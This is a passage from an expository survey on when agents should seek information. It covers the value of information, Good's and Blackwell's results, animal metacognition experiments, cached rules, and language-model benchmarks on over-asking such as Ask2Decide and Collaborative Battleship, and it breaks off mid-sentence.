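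De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, give the example of a recruiter who can ask whether a candidate would relocate or whether the candidate prefers coffee to tea. Either answer can provide one bit of information, but only the first is likely to matter to the recruiter. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, write that agents that choose questions by information gain usually keep asking until they reach a fixed budget or level of confidence, regardless of whether the answers help with the task. Such an agent meets the condition about its own knowledge but may not meet the one about its goal. Guessing games do little to reveal this difference, because the only goal is to identify the hidden object.

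The value of information is also limited as a measure because it requires a decision that the information could improve. De Lima and Yang point out that interviewers often have no such decision in mind, and that an unexpected remark about having worked at NASA may lead to a new line of questions. They asked 11 open language models whether particular arguments were worth pursuing for each of 71 debate topics. All the models gave high scores to an argument about multi-party systems when that was the topic. When the topic was collectivism, three models still scored the argument at 0.97 or above, while the Qwen models scored it at or near zero. The models' judgements therefore depended on the stated objective, but in different ways. Judging an argument when prompted is also easier than deciding to seek it during a task.

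Curiosity is a separate motive, which seeks information for its own sake. A curious agent might read both servers' configuration files even after learning which server to restart. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to build this motive into machines. Early designs rewarded an agent for observations it failed to predict. Such an agent can get stuck watching television static, because random noise never becomes predictable. Later designs reward learning progress, the rate at which the agent's predictions improve, so the agent gets no reward for watching static.

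Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language agents are not curious in this sense. A curious agent would have to predict how its environment responds, improve those predictions through its own actions, choose actions for the improvement it expects from them, and keep what it learned after the context is gone. A language model's parameters stay fixed while it works, so in their view it only varies what it samples and reads. They leave open whether computation within the context could partly meet these requirements. Even if they are right, language agents could gather information for a goal. The agent that restarts the right server needs the engineer's answer for only one more step, and the answer can stay in the context that long.

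An agent that over-asks, making requests with no value for its task, may be following a script, but it may also be curious or trying to reduce its uncertainty. Repeating the situation can help to separate these explanations, because an agent that already has a reliable answer has nothing more to learn from asking the same question.

### Why free information cannot hurt

All the negative net values in the staging-server case come from the amount deducted for asking. Without that deduction, asking would never lower the agent's expected gain. This follows from a more general result by Blackwell. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) calls one experiment more informative than another if it allows a statistician to do at least as well in every decision problem. He proved that this holds whenever one could reproduce the second experiment's results by adding noise to the first's, and he proved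 the converse for problems with two possible states. Others then proved the general equivalence, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed its restriction to finitely many outcomes.

An engineer who is right 95% of the time is a better source than one who is right 80% of the time, however much harm a wrong restart does, because randomly altering some of the first engineer's answers would reproduce the second's reliability. Ignoring an answer is the extreme case of randomly altering it, so any answer is at least as good as none.

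Most pairs of sources have no such ranking. If there are three servers, one colleague might know only whether the engineer means the first, and another only whether the engineer means the third. Which colleague is more useful depends on how bad each mistake would be. Expected information gain still ranks all questions without considering this, so it cannot match the value of information for every goal.

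The case of free information has a short proof, usually credited to I. J. Good (1967), though Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found a version in unpublished notes that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. An agent that acts now must pick one action for all the answers it might have heard. An agent that waits can pick the best action for each answer. Writing EU(a | y) for the expected gain from action a after answer y, the comparison is

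maxₐ Σ_y p(y) EU(a | y) ≤ Σ_y p(y) maxₐ EU(a | y)

The two sides are equal when a single action is best after every possible answer.

The proof assumes that learning the answer changes only the agent's beliefs, which isn't always true. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, using it up. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but not after reading a summary that names the villain. A later section covers agents for which reading does harm.

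The agent must also expect to use the answer well. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst action, and a prisoner whose captor will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. Language agents can fail less dramatically, as when fine-tuning taught some of the models described earlier to ask for clarification without improving their final answers much. If an agent restarts the wrong server one time in five even after a correct reply, the reply is worth 2 instead of 5.

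A less obvious assumption is that the agent can tell exactly what it has learned. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* describes an unmarked dial whose hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance locates the hand only to within one position. A bet on odd or on even costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so the observer bets on even and loses. The glance favors the losing bet at every position, so it would be better not to look. An observer who knew which three positions the glance had left open could infer that the hand was at the middle one, but Ahmed and Salow argue that inexact perception may not allow this.

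The theorem also depends on how the agent makes decisions. Skyrms shows that it fails if the agent treats its own choices as evidence about facts it cannot influence. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she expected the player to take it alone. A player who treats choices as evidence may refuse a free look inside, because after looking the player would take both boxes whatever was there, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. *Can free evidence be bad?*, by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, shows that the theorem also fails under plausible theories of agents with imprecise beliefs, who have no single probability for each possibility.

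Finally, the result applies only to a single decision-maker. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) and *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) both explain that more information can hurt a player in a game, because the other players respond to it. For example, an insurer will not sell fire cover to a customer who has found out whether the house will burn. Refusing free information can therefore be rational, especially for agents that negotiate with others.

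### Estimating the value with a language model

A real agent has no table of probabilities for its user's intentions. Dong and colleagues get the missing quantities by prompting a language model:

1. The model gives a probability for each possible value of θ, such as each of 15 diseases a patient might have.
2. It writes a few candidate questions with a fixed set of answers, for example five yes-or-no questions.
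3. For each question and each value of θ, it predicts the user's reply. Weighting these predictions by b gives p(y | q, b).
4. The program adds each possible reply to the conversation in turn, and the model estimates the probabilities again. This gives b_y.
5. The program calculates the net value of every question. It asks the best one if that value is positive, and otherwise it acts.

The test tasks included guessing one of 100 animals for a reward of 1 and diagnosing a patient for a reward of 10. In one example, each question carried a penalty of 0.05. Dong and colleagues' procedure stopped after eight questions about the animal, when the model was only 55% confident but another question was worth no more than the penalty. A rule of asking until the model was 90% confident took 17 questions to reach the same correct guess. In the diagnosis, the 90% rule stopped after nine questions with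 the wrong disease. Another question was still worth 0.70 at that point, so their procedure continued to a thirteenth question and changed its diagnosis.

With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the procedure had a combined score of 14.14 on these two tasks, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence rule. Always asking 20 questions about the animal and 10 about the disease scored slightly higher, at 14.40, but did much worse when the penalty was 0.05. In a flight-booking task, the procedure averaged 1.5 questions and matched the reward from always asking four. It gained little in online shopping, where not asking was marginally better at the higher penalty.

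The estimates were less reliable when the penalty for asking a question was higher. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the procedure beat the best alternative by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 but trailed it by 0.90 points at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the procedure could not do worse on average than never asking, so the model was probably overestimating how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases.

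The procedure also looks only one question ahead, which can make it stop too soon. Suppose two colleagues each name the right staging server 65% of the time, independently. One colleague's answer alone is worth nothing, because the agent would still do best to leave both machines alone. But if both name the same server, it is 78% likely to be the right one, and restarting it is worthwhile. The two answers together are worth about 0.89, but an agent that values questions one at a time would never ask the first.

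These questions are goal-directed by design, because the program around the model determines when to ask. They therefore show little about what the model would do alone. A simpler baseline, which prompted GPT-4.1 to ask questions until it was ready, is more informative. For each animal, the baseline asked about 18 questions and was right 68% of the time, while the full procedure asked about 12 and was right 76% of the time. For each diagnosis, the baseline asked about 6 questions and was right 53% of the time, while the full procedure asked about 8 and was right 78% of the time. The baseline thus asked too few questions in diagnosis, where mistakes carried the largest penalty. But its prompt mentioned neither the rewards nor the penalty for asking a question, so this does not show that the model would fail to take the stakes into account if the prompt included them.

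Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a similar method in which the model writes its hypotheses about the user's intent in plain language. Their method also accounts for corrections after the agent acts. If a wrong restart lost only 1 and the engineer then pointed to the right machine, guessing would gain 4.5 on average, while asking would gain 4. In their experiments, the method often correctly estimated that asking had no advantage over acting and accepting a correction. On a household-planning test, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask, which satisfied 44%. Reasoning models without the method were worse at predicting whether a question would help, and they asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

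## Cases that lie between a script and reasoning

A request can depend in more than one way on the agent's goal, its knowledge and what the answer could change, so some agents are hard to classify under these three conditions.

### Five hard cases

Suppose a new technician works from a checklist that requires asking "which one?" whenever the server list shows two machines with the requested label. The checklist's author added this step after a colleague restarted the wrong machine, but the technician doesn't know this. The technician therefore asks even when any staging server would satisfy the ticket, when a note on the desk gives the address, and when the ticket came from a monitoring program that cannot reply. These requests fail all three conditions, so the technician is following a script.

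The checklist's author and the technician together gather information for a goal, since the author wrote the line only because the answers matter. But the pair adapts slowly. If the company made its two servers interchangeable, the technician would keep asking needless questions until the author rewrote the line. A longer checklist, with a line for each exception its author had foreseen, would meet the conditions in those cases. A language model that learned from thousands of technicians who understood their own questions might do the same, because it would have learned many of the exceptions along with the question.

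An engineer with twenty years of experience may ask "which one?" without thinking. She doesn't ask when either machine will do, when she already has the address, or when nobody she can reach would know it. She meets all three conditions, so her question is goal-directed even though she calculates nothing. Psychologists would dispute calling it a habit, because they usually reserve that word for behaviour that persists after its result has lost its value. They would also want to know what happens when she doesn't ask, because if she starts to ask and then catches herself, a habit produced the question and a second process suppressed it.

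A model that plays a person in need of help is harder to judge, because the goal could belong to the model or to the character. Suppose a company trains its support staff with a language model that plays a confused customer. The model's instructions include the address of the customer's server and the fact that the customer has forgotten it. When the character asks "which server is mine?", the question fits the character's goal and ignorance, but the model already has the address, so it is not gathering information about the server. Requests from a helpful assistant can still count, even if the assistant is also a character that the model has learned to play, because what the assistant doesn't know is normally also missing from the model's context. These requests meet the conditions if they depend on what is missing and the agent uses the answers for its task.

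When a program around the model calculates the worth of each question, as in the procedure of Dong and colleagues, whether the agent meets the conditions depends on what counts as the agent. The whole system can meet them even though the model, which only supplies probabilities and candidate questions, might ask quite differently by itself. The whole system can also fail them. If a programmer has typed in the gains and losses for the two servers, and the user then writes that either will do, the program keeps asking until someone changes the numbers. The division between model and program matters when a developer moves the model to a different harness. For predicting how one finished product will behave, the division is arguably arbitrary, since a doctor who uses a risk calculator is still the one seeking a diagnosis.

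The last case is an enormous table that lists every possible history and gives the correct decision about asking for each one. Its requests vary correctly with the goal, the information already held and what an answer could change, so it meets all three conditions. Many critics would take this as proof that the conditions are too weak, because the table does no reasoning and whoever wrote it did all of it. The same objection applies to the checklist, but changing the situation reveals the problem there and would not reveal it in the table. Anyone who denies that the table's requests are goal-directed has to hold that goal-directed gathering also requires a certain kind of process inside the agent. That requirement is reasonable, but behaviour alone could not show whether an agent meets it.

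### Devaluation and contingency degradation

Psychologists faced the same problem with rats. A hungry rat may press a lever because it wants food and expects pressing to produce it. Alternatively, the sight of the lever may trigger pressing because food has often followed pressing in the past. The two accounts predict the same behaviour as long as the training conditions last.

Outcome devaluation separates them by making the food unattractive after training. Experimenters usually do this by making a rat ill after it eats the food. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of their behavior. They then taught one group to dislike the earned food and the other to dislike the free food. In the final test, the rats could press the lever but received no food.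 The rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than those that disliked the free food.

The test had to exclude food because rats that received pellets could have learned by trial and error that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without pellets, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced this food and that this food was bad. The comparison group rules out the explanation that any aversion makes a rat less active, and further tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

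As training continues, lever pressing tends to become less sensitive to the value of the food, and psychologists then call it a habit. A general drop in pressing is not a sign of goal-directed action either. In another experiment, rats pressed one lever for pellets and another for a sugar solution, then ate their fill of one of the two. Healthy rats pressed the lever for that food less. Rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, pressed both levers less. An agent that asks fewer questions of every kind after its goal changes would resemble the rats with brain damage.

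Contingency degradation keeps the food attractive but removes the link between pressing and food. Psychologists often measure this link as

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose food arrives in 10% of the seconds in which the rat presses and never otherwise, so ΔP is 0.10. If the experimenter then also delivers food in 10% of the seconds without a press, ΔP falls to zero, although food still follows pressing as often as before. A rat that presses because it expects pressing to produce food should slow down, while a rat whose pressing depends only on how often food has followed it should keep pressing at the same rate.

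An experimenter can apply devaluation to the staging-server agent by making the answer useless, for example by accepting either machine. To apply degradation, the experimenter can make asking pointless while the answer stays useful, for example by having the dispatcher send the address a minute later whether or not the agent asks. Neither procedure varies what the agent already knows when it decides whether to ask. Psychologists used a different kind of experiment to vary that.

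### Apes that look before they choose

In the tubes task, an experimenter hides food in one of several hollow tubes, sometimes in view of an ape and sometimes behind a screen. The ape may choose only one tube, but it can first bend down and look inside. Bending down takes a little effort and provides only information, so it serves the same purpose as asking a question.

In the first study of this kind, three chimpanzees and three orangutans looked before choosing more often when the screen had hidden the food from them. They always found food they had seen the experimenter hide. When they had not seen it hidden and had to wait five seconds before choosing, they found it in 81% of trials. Across all trials with the screen, they chose correctly 83% of the time when they looked first and 45% when they didn't, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two tubes.

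Their searches were far from ideal. After finding one of two tubes empty, they chose the other without checking it in only 27% of trials. When the researchers gave eleven chimpanzees three tubes, three never looked at all. The other eight often looked more than they needed to, continuing half the time after their first look had revealed the food. Children of about two and a half nearly always stopped looking once they had found the reward, but after seeing two empty tubes, they chose the third without checking it in only 5% of trials.

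Later versions varied the effort of looking and what the apes stood to gain from it. In *Do apes know that they could be wrong*, Call (2010) tested 26 apes and found that they were more likely to check a tube when more was at stake, even though they rarely chose wrongly after seeing where the food went. A review by Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, reports that when looking took more effort, apes cut back sharply on needless looking but kept looking when they needed to. Apes that could use sound as a clue also looked less after hearing the food rattle inside a tube. This pattern resembles weighing the value of information against the effort of getting it, and a fixed rule such as "look after a screen has been up" would not easily produce it.

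A simpler explanation remains, which psychologists call response competition. An ape that knows where the food is reaches for it at once, which leaves no time for looking. An ape that doesn't know has no strong urge to reach, so it looks around and happens to see the food. If this explanation is right, better food should strengthen the urge to reach and reduce looking, but the apes in Call's study looked more when the food was better. Subias and colleagues remain cautious about this result because apes may simply enjoy looking at good food.

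### Monkeys that decline memory tests

Another method lets an animal avoid a test it expects to fail. Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* describes a 2001 experiment in which rhesus monkeys saw an image and had to recognise it after a delay. On some trials, before the test images appeared, the monkeys could accept the test and win a favourite reward for a correct choice, or decline it for a guaranteed but less attractive reward. On other trials they had to take the test.

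Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they accepted than on the tests they had to take. Declining at random would not produce this difference. Suppose a monkey remembers the image in 60% of trials and otherwise guesses among four images. It would be right on 70% of compulsory tests, and on 70% of accepted tests if it declined at random. If it declined whenever it had forgotten, it would be right on all the tests it accepted. The monkeys also declined more often after longer delays, and they declined the great majority of tests when Hampton showed them no image to remember.

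An animal gains no information by declining a test, so experiments that offer this option examine only whether its choices depend on what it knows. Critics proposed that the choices might only appear to depend on this. In the earliest study, a dolphin had to tell a tone of 2,100 hertz from lower ones and could press a third paddle to replace a trial with an easier one. It pressed this paddle mostly for tones close to 2,100 hertz, where it made the most mistakes. Hampton points out that the dolphin may just have learned that those tones rarely led to a reward.

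An animal can learn when to decline a test from the average reward for each tone, without representing its own uncertainty. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a mistake −1 and declining 0.2. If the animal is right 90% of the time on a tone, it will answer, because answering yields 0.8 on average. If it is right only 55% of the time, it will decline, because answering yields 0.1. The same mechanism can explain why accuracy is higher on the tests the animal accepts. A tone sounds slightly different from trial to trial, and the animal declines when it sounds ambiguous, so the remaining trials are easier.

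Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, tried to rule out simple reinforcement learning by withholding feedback until the end of each block of trials. Monkeys and humans still declined the hardest trials. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals*, replied that such learning could still explain the monkeys' choices.

Hampton listed the mechanisms that could produce the behaviour and looked for experiments that excluded each one. An animal might rely on features of the test, its own hesitation, response competition or some form of introspection. His monkeys received new images every day, chose before they saw the test, and responded appropriately when there was nothing to remember. This leaves introspection as the most likely explanation of their behaviour, but he holds that conclusion tentatively because his list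 of alternatives is probably incomplete. He thought response competition was enough to explain behaviour in the tubes task. By 2024, according to Subias and colleagues, researchers broadly agreed that simple associative learning could not fully explain the results from great apes and some macaques, while the evidence on capuchin monkeys remained unclear.

Much of the remaining dispute is about whether an animal knows that it is uncertain or is merely uncertain. Peter Carruthers and a colleague argue that ignorance may make an animal anxious or curious, and that the animal then reacts to the feeling without being aware of what it doesn't know. This distinction matters less for the staging-server question than for animal minds. An ape that looks into a tube because ignorance makes it anxious still looks because it doesn't know where the food is, so it meets the condition about its own knowledge.

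A response learned by association can also be sensitive to what an animal knows. Hampton notes that an animal could learn to respond to its own memory state by the same rules as it learns to respond to a light. Such a response can still go wrong. Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, describes monkeys that were more confident about high-contrast images than low-contrast ones, although contrast didn't affect their accuracy. They apparently relied on a cue that usually goes with knowing the answer.

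### People also ask at the wrong times

People would fail a test that required every question to be worth the time and effort. Educational researchers have found that many students wait too long before asking for help, and that some decline it when it is offered. In a code-breaking game based on Mastermind, players tended to request hints late, often when they already had all the information they needed to break the code. Similarly, a traveller who packed a passport an hour ago may check for it again at the door.

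The players' late requests combine under-asking and over-asking. A hint is most useful while several codes are still possible and useless once only one remains. But a player who has not worked out what the clues imply can still benefit from a hint at that point. Whether the request was needless therefore depends on whether "what the agent already knows" includes everything that follows from its information. The same ambiguity arises when a language agent asks for an address it could have derived from two files it has read.

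With age, children get better at choosing when to ask for help and at using the answers. Earlier studies found that children aged 7 to 12 ask for help more often when their first answer is wrong or they feel unsure. Selmeczy, Kazemi and Ghetti (2023), in *Seeking versus receiving help*, gave children aged 5, 7 and 9 a memory test with optional hints that were right 75% of the time. The five-year-olds were more likely than the older children to follow the hints they had requested. Only the nine-year-olds were less confident after requesting a hint than when no help was available, as one would expect if they asked when unsure and remembered that the hint could be wrong.

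It is unreasonable to call an agent scripted just because it asks some needless questions, as long as its requests still change in the right direction.

### The argument from finite behaviour

A sceptic can grant all this and still deny that any behavioural test could tell a script from goal-directed gathering. The argument runs as follows:

1. Any behavioural evidence is a finite record of situations and responses.
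2. For every finite record, some set of rules, with one rule per situation, reproduces it exactly.
3. Such rules only match situations to responses, without weighing what an answer would be worth.
4. The record therefore fits the rules as well as it fits goal-directed gathering.
5. A record that fits two explanations equally well cannot favour either of them.
6. So no behavioural record can separate the two explanations.

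The first two premises are true if the rules can give probabilities where an agent responds differently to the same situation. The weak step is from the fourth to the fifth. Rules written after the results are known fit them perfectly but did not predict them. To be a serious rival, the rules must be fixed before the test, which can then include situations they don't cover.

Suppose an experimenter prepares 20 new combinations of goal, knowledge and available respondents, each of which calls for either asking or acting. A table without relevant entries would guess, and would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Even if an observer initially thought such a table 1,000 times more likely than goal-directed gathering, after 20 correct responses they should think goal-directed gathering about 1,000 times more likely than the table. This assumes that a goal-directed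 agent would get all 20 right.

The most useful combinations are those where simple rules conflict. Suppose either staging server will do for the restart, but the agent must also record which one the engineer had in mind. An agent following the rule "ask when two entries match" would ask, while one following the rule "don't ask when either server will do" would act without asking. An agent that considers what the answer is for will ask, because it needs the answer for the record.

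A table covering every situation would avoid guessing, but its size doubles with each independent yes-or-no fact. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Lampinen and colleagues tested, can hold at most 1.12 trillion bits at 16 bits per parameter. A table with one bit per situation would exceed that limit with 41 facts. Real conversations contain far more than 41 facts that could matter, so a model that responds well across them must have learned regularities instead of storing cases.

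Part of the objection still holds. The regularities a model finds may be short rules that also happen to work in new combinations, and the calculation above is evidence only against tables that guess. An experimenter also can't be certain that a combination is new to a language model, because nobody can fully search its training text for disguised versions of the same problem. Rats in a devaluation experiment have a known history, which is one reason the test is convincing for them. If a complete table and a calculating agent would respond identically in every possible situation, the sceptic is right that no behaviour could distinguish them.

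The sceptic's argument also does not apply to negative results. If an agent keeps making the same requests after they stop being useful, its behaviour does not fit goal-directed gathering, so the sceptic can no longer say that both explanations fit the record equally well.

### Cached rules

A cached rule explains many of these cases better than a script or reasoning does. The cues in a help-seeking script leave out the goal or what the agent knows. A cached rule also responds to features of the goal, the agent's knowledge and the person the agent could ask, if those features usually went with valuable answers during training. An agent following a cached rule does not weigh the value of an answer against the drawbacks of asking before each request, as a reasoning agent would.

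An agent might have a cached rule for the staging server: ask when two entries match, the context gives no address, the job needs one particular machine, and someone probably knows which one. An agent with this rule would pass every test so far in which one of these features is changed. The habitual expert may work this way, and so may a technician with a very good checklist.

A cached rule saves calculation, because an agent using it only has to recognise the kind of situation it is in. With 15 possible diseases and five candidate questions, the procedure of Dong and colleagues requires predicting 75 replies before asking anything.

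Training may also do little to improve on a rule that ignores the log and always asks. With the gains and losses used earlier, asking nets only 0.25 less than guessing when a log makes one server 95% likely. If the log appears in one training case in ten, always asking loses an average of only 0.025 per case. Such a small difference would have little effect on training that rewards good outcomes, and the agent might never learn to use the log.

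The rule then fails wherever that neglected feature matters. If the penalty for a question rises from 1 to 6 because the engineer is in the middle of an emergency, an agent that calculates will stop asking when the two servers are equally likely, since the answer is worth only 5. An agent with the cached rule will keep asking unless its training included questions with high penalties. The fine-tuned model in *When to Ask, When to Answer* is close to this, since the penalty for a question could not affect its decisions. The monkeys that trusted high-contrast images may also have a cached rule, based on a feature that normally accompanies knowledge.

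Attributing a request to a cached rule is incomplete without describing the range of situations in which the rule works. A rule that covers two or three features is close to a script, but one that stays accurate across unfamiliar goals, sources and drawbacks to asking behaves much like calculation. An agent may also use both, following the rule for routine tickets and calculating the value of a question only when a mistake would be serious.

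## Tests that change what information is worth

An agent that follows a cached rule should behave differently from one that calculates the value of information when the familiar cues stay in place but the penalty for asking, the usefulness of the answer or the task itself changes. In most experiments of this kind, language models have kept making requests after it stopped being worthwhile. An agent following a cached rule would do this, but so would one that miscalculates an answer's value, so each experiment also needs to check how well the agent can plan.

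### Raising the price of a question

You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, let models answer multiple-choice questions alone or hand them to an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point from either source, but consulting the expert cost a fixed fee f and a waiting charge w. If the model is right with probability c and the expert with probability a, consulting pays when

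a − f − w > c

The researchers asked seven open-weight models 2,291 questions under 54 combinations of a, f and w. They stated a in the prompt and estimated c separately. At the highest waiting charge, 1.5 points, a model scored at most −0.5 if it consulted the expert, even when the expert was right, and 0 if it answered wrongly on its own. The models still consulted the expert in 20.8 to 94.1% of trials, and six of the seven did so more often than when waiting was free.

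This failure was common but not universal in a wider check of 46 models. At the same charge, the rate was clearly above 5% in 28 of them and clearly above 50% in 16.

Poor arithmetic explains only part of it. When the seven models got the accuracy and cost figures as a plain numerical problem, they picked the option with the higher expected score only 58.5 to 69.0% of the time, although they could nearly always tell which of two numbers was larger. But even when the prompt gave the expected score of consulting, all seven asked more often at a waiting charge of 0.1 points than at 0.

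When consulting the expert deducted no points, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% had little effect on how often the models consulted it, with changes ranging from a fall of 4.3 percentage points to a rise of 5.6. This is evidence against the possibility that the models aimed for correct answers and ignored points. Such a model would consult the expert however many points it lost by doing so, but it should also have consulted the more accurate expert 42 to 72 percentage points more often.

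The models did respond to their own uncertainty. When waiting carried no penalty, they asked for help on 38.3 to 97.9% of the questions they were least confident about and on 0 to 52.0% of those they were most confident about. This fits a rule such as "ask when unsure", applied regardless of the penalty for waiting or the quality of the source. Telling the models that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points at stake, also increased asking by up to 23 percentage points in five of the seven models. Mentioning a wait seems to prompt asking even when there is no wait.

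Fine-tuning three of the models reduced the points they lost through bad decisions by 59 to 87% on new questions with charges in the training range. It does not seem to have taught them to calculate a − f − w. An agent that did so would treat a free expert who is right 80% of the time like one who is right 95% of the time and charges 0.15. Measured inconsistency between such equivalent offers rose from 0.05–0.10 before training to 0.11–0.31 after it. The low figures before training don't show that the models were calculating, since a model that ignores prices is also consistent. At waiting charges of 0.4 to 0.7 points, two of the models still did better than before fine-tuning, but SmolLM3-3B did worse, as a model using a cached rule with a limited range would.

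In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) studied what helps a model account for the reward it loses by gathering information. In their simplest task, a prize is in one of three boxes, and the model can either commit to a box or check one first. Each check multiplies the final reward by γ. Suppose the boxes have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of holding the prize. Committing at once is worth 0.5. If γ is 0.8, checking boxes until the prize's location is certain is worth 0.72. If γ is 0.4, the best plan that begins with a check is worth only 0.32, so the model should commit at once.

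Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed the optimal policy in 94% of 100 games when the prompt included the probabilities and the model could reason before acting. With the same information but no reasoning, it did so in 20%. The model could therefore work out the value of a check by reasoning, but it had no ready rule that led to the same choices without reasoning. When the prompt left out the probabilities, the model followed the policy in only 23% of games even with reasoning, but no agent could have followed it reliably, because the best choice depends on those probabilities.

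The same model did less well in more realistic tasks. On trivia questions with an optional search, it searched for 97.7% of the questions without reasoning and 61.4% with reasoning. The amount that searching reduced the reward varied, but even with reasoning the model adapted only weakly to the size of the reduction. It usually followed a cached rule based on its own knowledge, answering if it could think of a plausible name and searching otherwise.

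In a coding task, the model had to load a data file whose name gave clues to its format. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code straight away, and Ding and colleagues varied how much a test reduced the reward relative to a run. When a test preserved 64% of the reward, for example, a run preserved between 17% and 80%. The model always tested first, even after reinforcement learning on a reward that included these reductions. It began to adapt when the prompt contained estimated probabilities for each format, but after training, adding these estimates raised the average reward only from 0.259 to 0.268. Always testing first lost very little reward, which may be why reinforcement learning didn't change this behavior.

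### Useful facts and their twins

*From Questions to Decisions* tests whether agents ask about facts that matter. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and rostering nurses. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records. Before it submits a plan, it can use an optimisation solver and question a simulated operator who knows several facts missing from the records. The operator is modelled on 79 sessions with human participants.

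In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles and tries to minimise the total distance. According to the records, vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. An agent that hasn't asked could make the shortest plan for 11:40, which is impossible to carry out if the true time is 10:00. It could also plan for 10:00 to be safe. That plan works either way but is 35.3% longer than necessary if 11:40 is right. The benchmark labels each hidden fact with its regret, the loss that even the safest plan can incur when the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds:

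Δ = minₓ max{ ℓ(x; without the fact), ℓ(x; with the fact) }

The loss ℓ of a plan x is 1 if the plan cannot be carried out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, capped at 1. Under this loss, the regret of the 10:00 return is 0.353. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, and this fact serves as the twin. It has the same form as the 10:00 return, but its regret is 0 because the same plan is best whether or not it holds.

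A fact can affect the result without affecting the decision. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the regret is 0. Regret also depends on what else the agent has learned. Once the agent knows all the other hidden facts, the 10:00 return has a regret of only 0.007, while a 25-minute limit on rides, which has no regret by itself, has a regret of 0.141. The label is based only on the worst case and doesn't account for probability, so an agent that thinks a fact very unlikely might reasonably not ask about it, however high its regret.

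Three of the four models tested asked questions regularly, while the fourth, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost none. Before submitting their first plan, the three had learned 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of the twins. An operator volunteered some of this information. The models' own questions covered 36 to 39% of the facts that mattered and 27 to 31% of the twins. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, showed the clearest preference for facts that mattered, asking about 39% of them and 27% of the twins.

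The preference for facts that mattered over their twins disappeared on 17 large tasks with many flights, vessels or clients. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 24% of the facts that mattered and 21% of the twins, and the other two models asked about the twins slightly more often than the facts that mattered. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per large task, more than in any group of smaller tasks, so the change was not due to asking fewer questions.

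Weak planning could explain this, because an agent that can't solve a problem can't tell which facts would change the solution. The researchers checked by giving the models every hidden fact at the start. On the large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans then had an average loss of 0.07, compared with 0.88 when it had to ask for facts. Sol could solve these problems but still showed almost no preference for useful facts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a loss of 0.59 even with every fact, so weak planning is a good explanation for its results.

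But solving a problem with known facts is easier than working out which unknown facts would change the solution. The agent has to suppose that vehicle 1 is due back early, solve the problem again, compare the plans, and repeat this for every other vehicle and passenger. A model could plan well with full information, have the goal of finding the best plan, and still fail to do this. The small preference on easier tasks is at least in the right direction.

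The benchmark's rules also make asking harder than in most offices. The operator answers only questions about particular objects, so "any other constraints?" gets no information, although it is often the best question to ask a colleague. Submitting a plan can also be a way of asking. GLM-5.3 Flash reduced its average loss from 0.98 to 0.62 by revising plans the operator had rejected. The agents had been told that their first plan would count, but a model used to patient users may still act first and wait for corrections.

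Models also pay for useless information in simpler settings. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), a model can pay to test an imperfect partner before relying on it. One test would have reduced the expected cost by about 0.05, but its fee was 0.30. In the 32 scenarios where skipping the test was the best first step, seven models chose 108 tests between them. Of these, 61 had no expected benefit even before the fee, so they were more than slight misjudgements of a close decision. Some useless tests can still change a model's beliefs about the partner, which suggests that the models may have sought information without considering its purpose. According to Zhang's *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), *Not All Information Is Worth Asking For* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that language models pay for checks that cannot change their decision.

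### Questions scored by information gain

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) introduced Collaborative Battleship, in which two players work together to find ships hidden on an 8 × 8 board. On each turn, the Captain either shoots at a square or asks the Spotter, who can see the whole board, a yes-or-no question. The Captain has 15 questions and 40 shots. The researchers recorded 126 games played by 42 people, then had Llama-4-Scout, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play as Captain on the same boards.

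They scored each question by its expected information gain, with an allowance for wrong answers:

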